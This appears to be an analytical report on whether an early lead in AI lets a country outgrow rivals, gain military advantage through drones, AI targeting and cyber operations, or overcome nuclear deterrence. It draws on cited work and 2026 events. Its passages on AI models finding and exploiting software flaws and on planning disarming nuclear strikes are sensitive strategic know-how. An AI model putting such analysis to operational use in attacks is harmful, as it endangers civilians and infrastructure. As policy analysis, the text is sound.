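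A follower can use denial only if it controls something the leader needs. Today the leader, the United States, restricts China's access to chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from Epoch AI, reports research that finds China more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the chip supply chain. China is therefore badly placed to use denial, the more effective of the two policies.

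### Could one country outgrow the world?

Tom Davidson reaches a similar possibility by a simpler route in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). With AGI, extra output could pay for more AI workers and robots, which would produce still more, so growth would speed up as the economy got larger. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time in years and k is a constant shared by all countries. An economy that follows it grows at the yearly rate kY, so one that is twice as large grows twice as fast. Take economies of 30 and 20, with k chosen so that the larger one starts at a growth rate of 1/30, or 3.3 percent:

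| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio | Growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 1.5 | 3.3% and 2.2% |
| 15 | 60 | 30 | 2 | 6.7% and 3.3% |
| 27 | 300 | 50 | 6 | 33% and 5.6% |
| 29 | 900 | 56 | 16 | 100% and 6.3% |

If both economies had grown at the same steady rate, the ratio would have stayed at 1.5. The equation gives the larger economy infinite output in year 30, so it can only describe a period before physical limits take over. Most of the divergence comes in the last few years before then, when growth is far beyond anything in history. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much, and the argument fails without that acceleration.

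Davidson then considers four objections.

Countries that trade grow together, so the relevant size is that of the whole trading bloc. The United States has about a quarter of world output. If everyone got the same AI at once, other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson thinks a leader in AGI might reach that share, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. He also points out that the United States and its allies together already have more than half.

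No country makes everything it needs, so a leader that stopped trading would lose output. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson replies that if ending trade cut everyone's output to a third, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half, and that rapid growth would soon make up for the loss. The first point assumes equal losses. If the leader began with 60 percent of output and fell to a third of that, while the others fell only to half of theirs, each side would have 20 percent of the original total and the lead would be gone. The leader could avoid this by decoupling gradually, but that would also give the others time to prepare.

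Davidson finds diffusion, the spread of technology to other countries, the most convincing objection to the idea that an early lead would last or widen. Followers can copy discoveries that the leader has to make for itself, which is how Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States for decades. American AI companies would also compete to sell their services abroad, because AI is worth most when combined with factories, workers and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. For example, an American AI might direct the building of new robots in a German factory, and those robots would be in Germany. To stop this, Washington would have to block sales that its own companies want to make. Davidson thinks that would probably take either a small group that had seized power or an American-led bloc determined to outgrow authoritarian states, perhaps by extending today's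 chip controls.

If 51 of 100 equal partners leave the other 49 behind, they set a precedent for 26 of the 51 to do the same, so each partner has reason to refuse at the start. Davidson doubts that this would stop anyone. A shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single country's government can prevent parts of the country from breaking away.

Davidson adds that a leader could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. This would mostly preserve an existing advantage, unless a country with 60 percent of output could somehow take nearly all the resources.

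### How fast copying would have to be

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, thinks that Davidson overrates diffusion. If AI made a leading country progress a hundred times faster than normal, its rivals, copying at human speed, would still need months to take a new product apart and learn to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. At that pace, a six-month lead would equal fifty years of ordinary progress. Leaks would also become rarer, because AI systems would replace the employees whom a rival could recruit as spies.

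Davidson answers that followers would have AI as well. If AI speeds up invention a hundredfold, it should speed up copying about as much, since copiers start with clues such as the product itself. Kokotajlo agrees that this would hold if both sides had similar AI, but expects the follower's systems to be far too weak during the decisive months. They disagree mainly about how far behind the follower's AI would be and how quickly the leader could turn better AI into factories and robots. If the physical build-up took years, followers would have time to obtain good AI and build up too.

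A little evidence suggests that AI already helps followers to copy. In an Epoch AI experiment described in *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 used published security fixes to work out how to attack six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. This is reverse engineering from clues, as Davidson describes, but software is much easier to reverse-engineer than a chip factory.

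### How far China trails

The lag between Chinese and American models is the best available measure of diffusion in AI. Epoch AI reports an average lag of seven months since 2023, but the lag has ranged from four months to fourteen. Whether it is growing depends on how it is measured.

Test scores suggest that China is catching up with the US in AI. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures showing that the performance gap averaged 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, then fell to 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June. Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7 percent in the spring, according to Caixin Global (2026), and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 percent in October.

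Estimates in months look less favourable to China. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, perform as well on cybersecurity as closed models did six to seven months earlier. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that China may be up to nine months behind. The American frontier had advanced earlier that month, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. The model scored 174 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, five points above the previous record and more than the trend predicted.

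Part of the disagreement comes from how the lag is measured. Companies release models at irregular intervals, so a Chinese model rarely matches the score of an earlier American one exactly. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that matching it to the next American model above or below makes the lag look too long or too short, and that comparing smooth trends works better.

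*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average gap of 8 index points between open and closed models. But according to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that pace a rise of 8 points takes about seven months, not four. Either the paper's method gives a shorter estimate of the lag, or the frontier was moving faster than its trend.

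Models with similar scores can also differ greatly in practical use. In *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (Huxiu, 2026), a Chinese analyst judged that Chinese models were close to American ones in ordinary conversation, document reading and short videos, but much less reliable in long, multi-step programming tasks. The analyst expected Chinese models to take another one to two years to catch up in those tasks, and businesses worldwide to take two to four years to adopt them on a comparable scale. The analyst attributed the American advantage partly to data from users' real work, the learning effect that Sytsma calls β. This is one person's judgement, but it is among the few pieces of evidence for the effect.

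The lag has moved up and down for three years without clearly closing or growing. That is poor evidence that the lead widens by its own effects, but it doesn't show that the lead is dissolving either. A steady lag would be expected if Chinese labs keep catching up while American labs keep gaining new advantages, such as more chips. The comparison also covers models rather than incomes. According to a summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, DeepSeek's efficient models narrowed the gap in capability without necessarily narrowing the gaps in deployment and infrastructure.

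### What chip controls and copying have done

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but some chips still get through. Stewart reports that trade data suggest smugglers sent about $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. Even so, China has only about a seventh as much compute as the United States. This ratio could change quickly in either direction, because the capacity that the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to Bogaart and colleagues.

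It is hard to say how much of the hardware gap is due to the controls, since American companies were also investing far more. The effect on models seems modest so far. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier with a seventh of the compute, partly because scarcity pushed them to be more efficient. If the effect of learning from deployment were near the top of Sytsma's range, the American advantage in chips and adoption should have opened a fast-growing technology gap by now. Either learning from deployment has a much weaker effect, or copying has largely offset it.

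Some copying needs only published information. Davidson thinks OpenAI's announcement of o1, its first reasoning model, made similar systems much easier to build because it included a graph showing that performance rose with the computation spent on an answer. DeepSeek-R1 followed soon after. Developers can also train a model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. Any company that sells access to its model is exposed to this. Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese labs. If their lag now grows while their supply of chips stays the same, that would suggest distillation had been keeping the lag short. It is unknown how much outright theft contributes, since neither thieves nor victims have much reason to publicise it.

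### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The case that an early lead will widen is strongest if AI speeds up its own development, and there is now some direct evidence on this. Staff of the evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

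Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. This suggests that Anthropic thinks its rivals could copy some of the methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

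METR's estimate makes a positive value of *a* more plausible but does not establish it. For a lead to feed on itself, AI has to speed up the leader's research more than the follower's. METR found an acceleration of only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. This may mean that Anthropic is pulling ahead, though METR also suggests that the earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. Chinese labs, whose models are only months behind, can also use AI for research.

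Sytsma's formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. If AI is responsible for four-fifths of a doubling in speed, and a quarter of that stays out of the follower's reach, AI adds 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 1.4 ≈ 0.14 log points a year to the technology gap. With a decay rate of 0.14 a year, the gap would stop growing once the leader's technology was about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. The lead would be large but bounded, provided that the speed-up itself did not keep increasing. If followers got the same speed-up from their own AI, it would add nothing to the gap.

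If the frontier advanced faster, the same lag in months would also mean a larger gap in capability. At 14 index points a year, a seven-month lag is a gap of about 8 points. At twice that pace, it would be a gap of about 16 points, and China would have to cut its lag to three and a half months to keep the gap from growing.

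## Military advantage from AI below the nuclear level

A country can be months ahead in AI models and gain nothing on the battlefield, because its armed forces must first turn the models into tools their units can use. Some forces do this much faster than others, so how long a military edge lasts depends both on how far behind rivals' models are and on how quickly rivals can adopt the same tools.

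### Who can adopt a military innovation

The best-known theory of how military innovations spread is the political scientist Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory. In *The diffusion of military power*, a dissertation that later became a book, Horowitz argues that adopting an innovation takes money and organisational change. The financial barrier is highest when each unit of equipment is expensive and has few commercial uses. The organisational barrier is highest when a force has to change whom it recruits, how it trains and how it fights.

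Expensive innovations tend to benefit states that are already rich and powerful, but those that need a lot of reorganisation can benefit challengers. This is because a leading military has more to dismantle, and its senior officers often owe their rank to the old way of fighting.

Chavez's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz, 2010) describes how the book's theory applies to three military innovations. Nuclear weapons were very expensive but needed little reorganisation, so they widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else. Aircraft carriers needed both money and reorganisation, and most navies chose to counter them with submarines and anti-ship missiles rather than build their own. The dreadnought, a battleship far superior to earlier ones, helped Germany gain on Britain, which had a large fleet of older ships to replace.

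The theory is easier to apply in hindsight. A government can look up the price of a drone, but it cannot easily know whether an army is flexible enough to use drones well until the army has tried. Horowitz acknowledges that, for this reason, explanations based on a military's culture can become circular.

Horowitz (2018) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that an early lead in military AI will be short if the most useful systems resemble commercial ones, because rivals will copy them quickly. The lead will last longer if those systems depend on classified data and purely military research. Even forces with the same technology can get very different results from it. In 1940 Germany, France and Britain all had tanks, radios and aircraft, but the Germans had worked out how to combine them.

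### Three uses with different demands

Drones, targeting software and cyber operations differ in what they cost and how much reorganisation they need, so the theory gives a different answer for each:

| Use of AI | Cost | Organisational change | Likely to benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap autonomous drones | Low, with many commercial parts | Large for forces organised around crewed aircraft, ships and tanks | Smaller states and newer forces |
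| AI-assisted targeting and command | High, because it needs satellites, data and long-range weapons | Small for analysing images, large for running a battle | Rich, established militaries, at least for image analysis |
| AI-driven cyber operations | Very high to train a frontier model, low to run a copy | Small for agencies that already do this work | States with the best models, until others obtain similar ones |

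Horowitz uses Project Maven, the American programme that began by using AI to analyse drone video, as an example of AI that was easy to adopt. It sped up a tedious job and threatened no powerful group of officers. Software that coordinates a whole battle would be much more disruptive, because it would change which skills lead to promotion.

The American record on drones broadly fits the theory. The US Navy bought a carrier drone that refuels crewed jets instead of an armed one. Horowitz and Kahn, in *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, put American spending on fielding cheap precision weapons at less than 0.5 percent of the defence budget. Boot, in *The Iran War's Hard Lessons*, counts 16,000 drones in the US military in 2026, while Ukraine planned to build seven million that year. Most of Ukraine's drones are small and short-lived, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Ukraine was also fighting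 for survival, which may explain more of the gap than organisational flexibility does.

Under pressure, the United States moved quickly, copying Iran's Shahed-136 attack drone and having its own version, LUCAS, ready in eighteen months. The leading military power was copying a much weaker one, as the theory would predict for a cheap weapon made largely from commercial parts.

### The offence-defence balance

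The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* defines it as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the defender's forces. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome a $1 million defence, the ratio is 3 to 1 and defence has the advantage. The balance can differ between forms of conflict, so AI could make cyberattacks easier and invasions harder.

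Many scholars think that war is more likely when attacking is easy, because states then have more to fear from each other. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a more complicated model, in which states do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when offence has a moderate one. With a moderate offensive advantage, states have to arm heavily to deter attacks, and the wars that still happen are large. A large offensive advantage makes war likely, but the wars are shorter and cheaper.

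Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that the balance can also change direction as both sides invest more. If a country builds a wall along half its border, an attacker can go round it, so the wall achieves little. If the country spends twice as much and covers the whole border, the wall becomes far more than twice as useful. When both sides have few resources, extra investment helps the attacker exploit gaps. Once both have enough for the defender to close the gaps, further investment helps the defender.

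This reversal requires that the defender can cover every point of attack and usually wins at a point it has fully covered. Missile defence probably doesn't meet the first condition, because interceptors sometimes miss and a defender cannot fill the sky with them. The expected number of hits is

hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

where A is the number of attacking missiles, D is the number of interceptors, P is the chance that an interceptor destroys its target and Q is the chance that a surviving missile hits. Suppose that a ship fires two interceptors at each missile, each interceptor works 80 percent of the time and every surviving missile hits. Then 4 percent of the missiles get through. An attack with 50 missiles produces 2 hits, and one with 500 produces 20, although the ship has ten times as many interceptors too.

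A drone defending against a swarm can hover and attack several targets in turn, so a large enough number of defensive drones might cover all the approaches to a ship or base. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this plausible but far from certain.

### Finding and fixing software flaws

The clearest application of their argument is to "zero days", software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose that a system has N flaws, and that the attacker finds A of them and the defender D, each at random. The attacker can then expect to have

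zero days = A × (N − D) / N

provided that neither side finds more than N. With 100 flaws and equal effort, the attacker's zero days first increase and then disappear, as the middle column below shows.

The formula treats every flaw that the defender finds as closed. In practice, organisations have to install the fixes, and many do so slowly. If defenders fix only a share p of the flaws they find before an attack, the attacker can use A × (1 − pD/N) flaws. The right-hand column shows the result when they fix half:

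| Flaws found by each side, out of 100 | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if defenders fix half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

If defenders fix half or less of the flaws they find, better tools on both sides help the attacker, however good the tools become. The speed of repairs could therefore matter more than the quality of the AI. Publishing a fix also reveals to attackers where the flaw was, as in Epoch AI's Firefox experiment.

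AI may help attackers and defenders discover the same software flaws, particularly if they use similar models. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that this helps the defender, because an attacker gains nothing from a flaw that the defender has already fixed. A state loses this protection if its rival has a much better model.

In 2019, people could still find flaws that automated tools missed. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI find and exploit flaws better than most human specialists, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours during a government test. If a model can find flaws in a system within hours, the system probably has many more, which would put its defenders at a stage where better tools help attackers.

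However, that test is limited evidence of military power. A list of flaws does not show how serious they are, or whether an enemy could reach the systems from outside and disable them for long enough to affect a battle. American agencies, including the National Security Agency, have been testing Mythos for both defence and espionage. These aims conflict, because once an agency reports a flaw for repair, its spies will soon be unable to use it.

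Open-weight models trail closed ones in cybersecurity by little more than half a year, so an advantage from exclusive access to a closed model may last only about that long. A state would keep some of the benefit afterwards if it used those months to repair its own systems, but it would lose much of it if it only collected flaws in other countries' systems, because its rivals would find the same flaws as they obtained similar models.

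### Drones in Ukraine

Ukraine provides the most evidence on cheap drones. ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) reports that Ukrainian drones caused 302,000 Russian casualties between January and late October 2026, or about a thousand a day. Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026) reports that one branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, hit more than 20,000 Russian troops in November. These figures come from the Ukrainian side, which has every reason to exaggerate them. They are also a poor measure of AI, because people fly many of the drones by video.

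Drones have also taken over work that used to put soldiers in danger. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) reported that machines increasingly held Ukraine's front line. Ground robots carried out more than 30,000 missions in October, up from 7,511 in January, according to *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026). Many of these missions delivered supplies or evacuated the wounded. For a country with fewer people than its enemy, sparing soldiers this work may be as valuable as drone strikes.

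Weather still limits drones. *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Ukrainian drones hit 437 Russian troops when Russia attacked in fog on 13 November, down from 688 the day before.

Drones have not ended the war either. *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again* (Rushton, 2026) describes record Russian losses in October and a new daily record of 2,980 on 8 November, while Russia kept attacking and negotiators met in Abu Dhabi. Russia has also adopted drones on a huge scale and aims to build up to a thousand long-range Geran-2s, its version of the Shahed, every day. Horowitz (2018) describes a similar history for the machine gun, which helped attackers when only they had it but contributed to the stalemate of the First World War once both sides had it.

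### Maven and the war on Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the main test of AI-assisted targeting. By then Maven had grown into a command and intelligence platform built on Palantir's software. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours, and 13,000 within a month. One of the first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

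It is hard to tell how much of this speed came from AI. Two powerful air forces had time to prepare their opening strikes, and the reports give no estimate of how fast they would have been without Maven. After the first day, the average fell to roughly 400 targets a day. By then, the supply of weapons and worthwhile targets may have limited the campaign more than the speed of analysis did.

Fast targeting also risks fast mistakes. On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab, killing 156 civilians, 120 of them children, by O'Connor's count. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon had not published its own findings by late November.

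The causes are in dispute, and most accounts rely on unnamed officials:

- Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, stresses that the site had changed and nobody had adequately updated the intelligence record.
- Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation that also blames staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI.
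- EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school as a target, but also quotes David Petraeus, a retired US general, who believes that a person made the final decision.

These accounts can all be true. A person may have approved a recommendation that was based on an old record, with too little time or too few colleagues to check it. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this kind of error. US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), now uses more AI to verify intelligence.

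The campaign badly damaged Iran's armed forces but did not achieve its larger aims. Boot notes that it neither toppled the regime nor secured Iran's enriched uranium, and that Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz. In July the American commander reportedly told Washington that his forces had "mostly exhausted" their list of targets. Iran was still attacking US forces and shipping in November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Maven could help US forces get through their target list sooner, but it could not ensure that the strikes would change Iran's policy.

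### Revolution or arithmetic

Those who think AI and drones are revolutionising war stress what weaker states can now do. Scharre (2026) argues that the United States will not have the advantage in drones and AI that it once had in stealth and precision weapons. In *Iran and the new arithmetic of war*, Zakaria reports that the United Arab Emirates alone faced 1,422 drones and 246 missiles in eight days. A Shahed drone costs about $35,000. By Boot's figures, each Patriot missile that defenders fired at one cost $3.4 million, nearly a hundred times as much.

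Sceptics argue that organisation, industry and stocks of weapons still decide wars. The United States and its partners fired more than 1,700 Patriot missiles in sixteen days. Lockheed made about 600 in 2025, and at that rate replacing them would take almost three years. The US Army also used up its stock of a new precision missile. Rendall and colleagues note the sceptics' broader point that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they matter.

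These positions overlap. Cheap drones are revolutionary largely because states can build so many of them, which makes factories more important. Cheap defences can also work against them. Ukraine shoots down more than 90 percent of Russia's Shaheds with the help of interceptor drones that cost as little as $1,000, so the lopsided exchange in the Gulf partly reflected a failure to prepare. The main disagreement is over whether better AI can make up for too few weapons. In Iran, AI mostly seems to have led the United States to use its weapons faster.

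### What this implies for Taiwan

Taiwan is a self-governing island that China claims and the United States might defend. If cheap drones transform war, they should make a Chinese landing harder. Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate their model with the Allied landings in Normandy in 1944. The Allies misled Germany about where they would land, which forced it to spread its troops thinly. Larger forces on both sides would have let Germany defend every likely beach. Taiwan could defend its own likely landing beaches this way if it had enough drones. AI that analyses satellite images could also make it harder for an invasion fleet to hide its destination.

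But China could bombard or blockade Taiwan instead of invading it. In the missile model, larger arsenals on both sides favour the attacker. Iran also kept most tankers out of the Strait of Hormuz despite facing a much stronger navy. If China and Taiwan could each stop the other's ships, Taiwan would suffer more, because it imports nearly all its energy. Drones might therefore protect Taiwan from an invasion but not from a siege.

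The United States has worse prospects if industrial capacity and weapons stockpiles decide the outcome. Boot cites warnings that it could run out of key munitions within a week of war with China, and the fighting in Iran has worsened the shortage. Lockheed hopes to make about 500 long-range anti-ship missiles a year, but only after several years of investment. China would fight close to home and has a larger manufacturing base. A lead of several months in AI models could help American commanders choose better targets for each missile, but it would not make up for a shortage of missiles that take years to replace.

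Organisation could also hold China back. Horowitz noted in 2018 that China's navy had worked on carrier operations for two decades and was only beginning to become competent at them. China has not fought a major war since 1979, and a landing on Taiwan would require ships, aircraft, missile units and troops to work together under fire. AI could help coordinate these forces. Horowitz warned that China's military might shift the balance in the Asia-Pacific if it developed battle-management software faster than the United States, or was more willing to use it, and the software worked as intended.

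Cyberattacks would probably matter most in the opening days of a war, when either side could use software flaws it had kept secret to disrupt ports, power and communications. Using a flaw risks revealing it, and defenders would then start to repair the damage. A state with better AI models could keep finding new flaws, but it would need enough ships and missiles in place to exploit each disruption before it ended.

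## Whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence

A war over Taiwan would pit two nuclear powers against each other, and the losing side could threaten to use nuclear weapons. As long as such threats are credible, they limit what even a much stronger state can do to a nuclear-armed rival. Some writers expect a lead in AI to remove that limit.

### The argument for dominance

These writers call such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) cites a definition of it as superiority great enough for "complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the leader can get its way in every field and keep that position indefinitely. It notes that the leader would also have to reduce the harm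 it expected from retaliation to a level it could accept.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks superintelligence would give its owner this advantage. The argument in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, has four steps:

1. AI takes over AI research, and progress becomes so fast that a lead of months separates roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones.
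2. The leader puts billions of automated scientists and engineers to work on weapons and gets a century of military progress in less than a decade.
3. The new weapons defeat nuclear deterrents. Better sensors find submarines and mobile launchers, mouse-sized drones sabotage warheads, and robot factories build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.
4. The leader can now destroy any rival's forces without heavy losses, so it dominates every state that lacks superintelligence.

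The first step depends on whether an early lead in AI widens, which is unsettled. Aschenbrenner supports the second step with the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000, using technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The war supports the claim that better technology can beat a large army, but it is not evidence for the third step, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Amadori and colleagues note that the argument also assumes the leader can keep control of its superintelligence.

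### What the leader would have to defeat

A nuclear deterrent rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which states protect in different ways. The United States spreads its warheads among underground silos, submarines and bombers. Britain relies on submarines alone, while Russia and China also have missiles on large trucks that can move between hiding places.

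To escape retaliation, an attacker must either destroy the rival's nuclear weapons before launch, which strategists call a disarming or "splendid" first strike, or stop nearly all the weapons the rival launches. A state could combine the two, using its defences to stop the few weapons that its first strike missed. It could also attack the rival's command network to delay the order to retaliate.

James Fearon doubts that AI will make either possible. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he explains that an invader once had to defeat a country's army before it could destroy the country's cities, so a state's safety depended on the size of its forces and of the economy behind them. Nuclear weapons changed this. A state with a secure second strike can destroy an invader's cities even while its own army is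 losing, so it is very dangerous to invade even if its economy is tiny.

Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7 percent of the population of the United States and 2 percent of China's. Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, said in an 80,000 Hours interview (2026) that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output. Yet they cannot safely invade North Korea, and the United States has failed to make it give up its weapons programme. A thousandfold gap is far larger than most forecasts of the gap AI could create between the United States and China in twenty years.

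North Korea is an ambiguous example because factors other than nuclear weapons may have deterred an invasion. It could also devastate Seoul with conventional missiles, as Fearon acknowledges, and it has a defence treaty with China. No country invaded it between the end of the Korean War in 1953 and its first nuclear test in 2006. Russia may be a better example. Winter-Levy puts the American economy at about fifteen times the size of Russia's, but the United States still has limited leverage over issues that Moscow cares about enough to risk nuclear war.

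Fearon compares conflict between major powers without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if the weaker side cares more about the outcome. Nuclear weapons turn the conflict into an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a poor state that cares intensely can outbid a rich one that cares less. War remains possible, especially over places such as Taiwan, where both sides may accept a high risk of nuclear war.

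### Why nobody could trust a disarming strike

A first strike would need thousands of sensors, missiles, computers and people to work correctly at nearly the same moment, and nobody can rehearse it against the real target. Fearon thinks even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate the chance of success, because its simulations would depend on assumptions nobody could check.

The defender can make the attacker's task harder without having advanced AI of its own:

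- It can build decoys, which add false targets.
- Its commanders can choose routes or hiding places by tossing a coin. An AI cannot predict the result if it lacks the detailed physical information that determines the toss.
- It can keep nuclear systems off outside networks, a practice called air-gapping, and send orders with random codes printed on paper.
- It can hide weapons on the seabed or in remote orbits, or move missile submarines into large lakes such as Superior and Baikal.

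The more targets an attacker must destroy, the more reliable the attack on each one must be. If the attacker destroys each of *n* targets with probability *r*, and the failures are independent, the chance of destroying them all is rⁿ. A submarine counts as one target, although it may carry as many as 200 warheads.

| Attack | Chance of destroying every target | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|
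| 200 targets, 99% reliability against each | 13% | 2 |
| 200 targets, 99.9% against each | 82% | 0.2 |
| 200 targets, 99.99% against each | 98% | 0.02 |
| 190 targets at 99.9%, 10 mobile ones at 90% | 29% | 1.2 |
| 200 targets at 99.9%, with a 10% chance that one more is hidden | 74% | 0.3 |

A few hard targets can ruin an otherwise excellent attack. Hidden weapons also limit the chance of total success, and better missiles cannot raise that limit. If there is a 10 percent chance that the attacker's target list is incomplete, the chance of total success is at most 90 percent.

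Attacks on different weapons would often fail for the same reason. The same faulty software might guide every missile, or one leak might warn the whole enemy force. In the extreme case, all 200 attacks succeed or fail together. With an average reliability of 99 percent, the chance of destroying every weapon is then 99 percent, compared with 13 percent if the attacks fail independently, but in the remaining 1 percent of cases every weapon survives. Adding a shared risk to the independent ones lowers the chance of complete success. With 99.9 percent reliability against each target, a 5 percent risk that the whole plan is compromised reduces that chance from 82 to 78 percent. The attacker would have to guess the size of the shared risk, since it could not run the attack several times to measure it.

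### The limits of sensor fusion

In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), RAND researcher Edward Geist makes a stronger claim than Fearon. To find every weapon, an attacker must combine reports from many sensors into one accurate picture, which is called sensor fusion. Geist argues that no computer can do this reliably enough. Lin's review of the book, *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), explains two reasons.

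The sensor reports may be wrong, and the enemy may have planted some of them. To decide which to ignore, the attacker needs a theory of which sources are reliable, but the data behind that theory may be unreliable too. In a radio interview on the website of the American public station KBIA (2023), Geist said that a bigger computer cannot make up for missing knowledge.

The other reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how much work a calculation takes. Suppose two satellite images, taken an hour apart, each show twenty similar trucks. There are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, ways to match the trucks across the two images. A computer can find the best match without checking every possibility. With three or more images, no known method always finds the best match in a reasonable time. Extra images can rule out false matches, but they can also increase the computing work faster than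 the attacker can add computers.

Lin notes that the proofs of difficulty apply to the worst cases, so real battlefields may be easier, and that programs can often find a nearly optimal answer quickly. Both points help an ordinary commander, who can tolerate missing a few tanks, more than someone planning a disarming strike. One missed submarine could destroy dozens of cities, and the defender will try to create the worst case. Even so, the mathematics does not rule out success against a careless defender. Winter-Levy, who otherwise largely agrees with Geist, hesitates to call the problem unsolvable for very advanced AI.

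Geist also expects AI to be most useful to the side that is hiding. A defender knows its own forces and can test decoys against its own sensors, while the attacker has to guess what the defender has changed. One chapter of *Deterrence under Uncertainty* describes "fog-of-war machines", AI systems that deceive enemy sensors. In a review, Karadeniz (2025) considers them among the book's most inventive ideas.

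### Near-perfect defence

A missile defence has less than thirty minutes to detect, track and hit warheads that travel at about twenty times the speed of sound. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over twenty years and stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's.

Aschenbrenner's answer is to build far more interceptors. If interceptors fail independently, firing ten at each warhead, each with an 80 percent chance of a hit, lets through only one warhead in ten million, according to the missile formula that Garfinkel and Dafoe use. But if a new decoy has a 5 percent chance of fooling them all, the defence has a 5 percent chance of collapsing, however many interceptors the leader has built. Aschenbrenner also cites the defeat of an Iranian attack on Israel, in which defenders reportedly stopped 99 percent of some 300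 missiles. At the same rate, ten of 1,000 nuclear warheads would get through.

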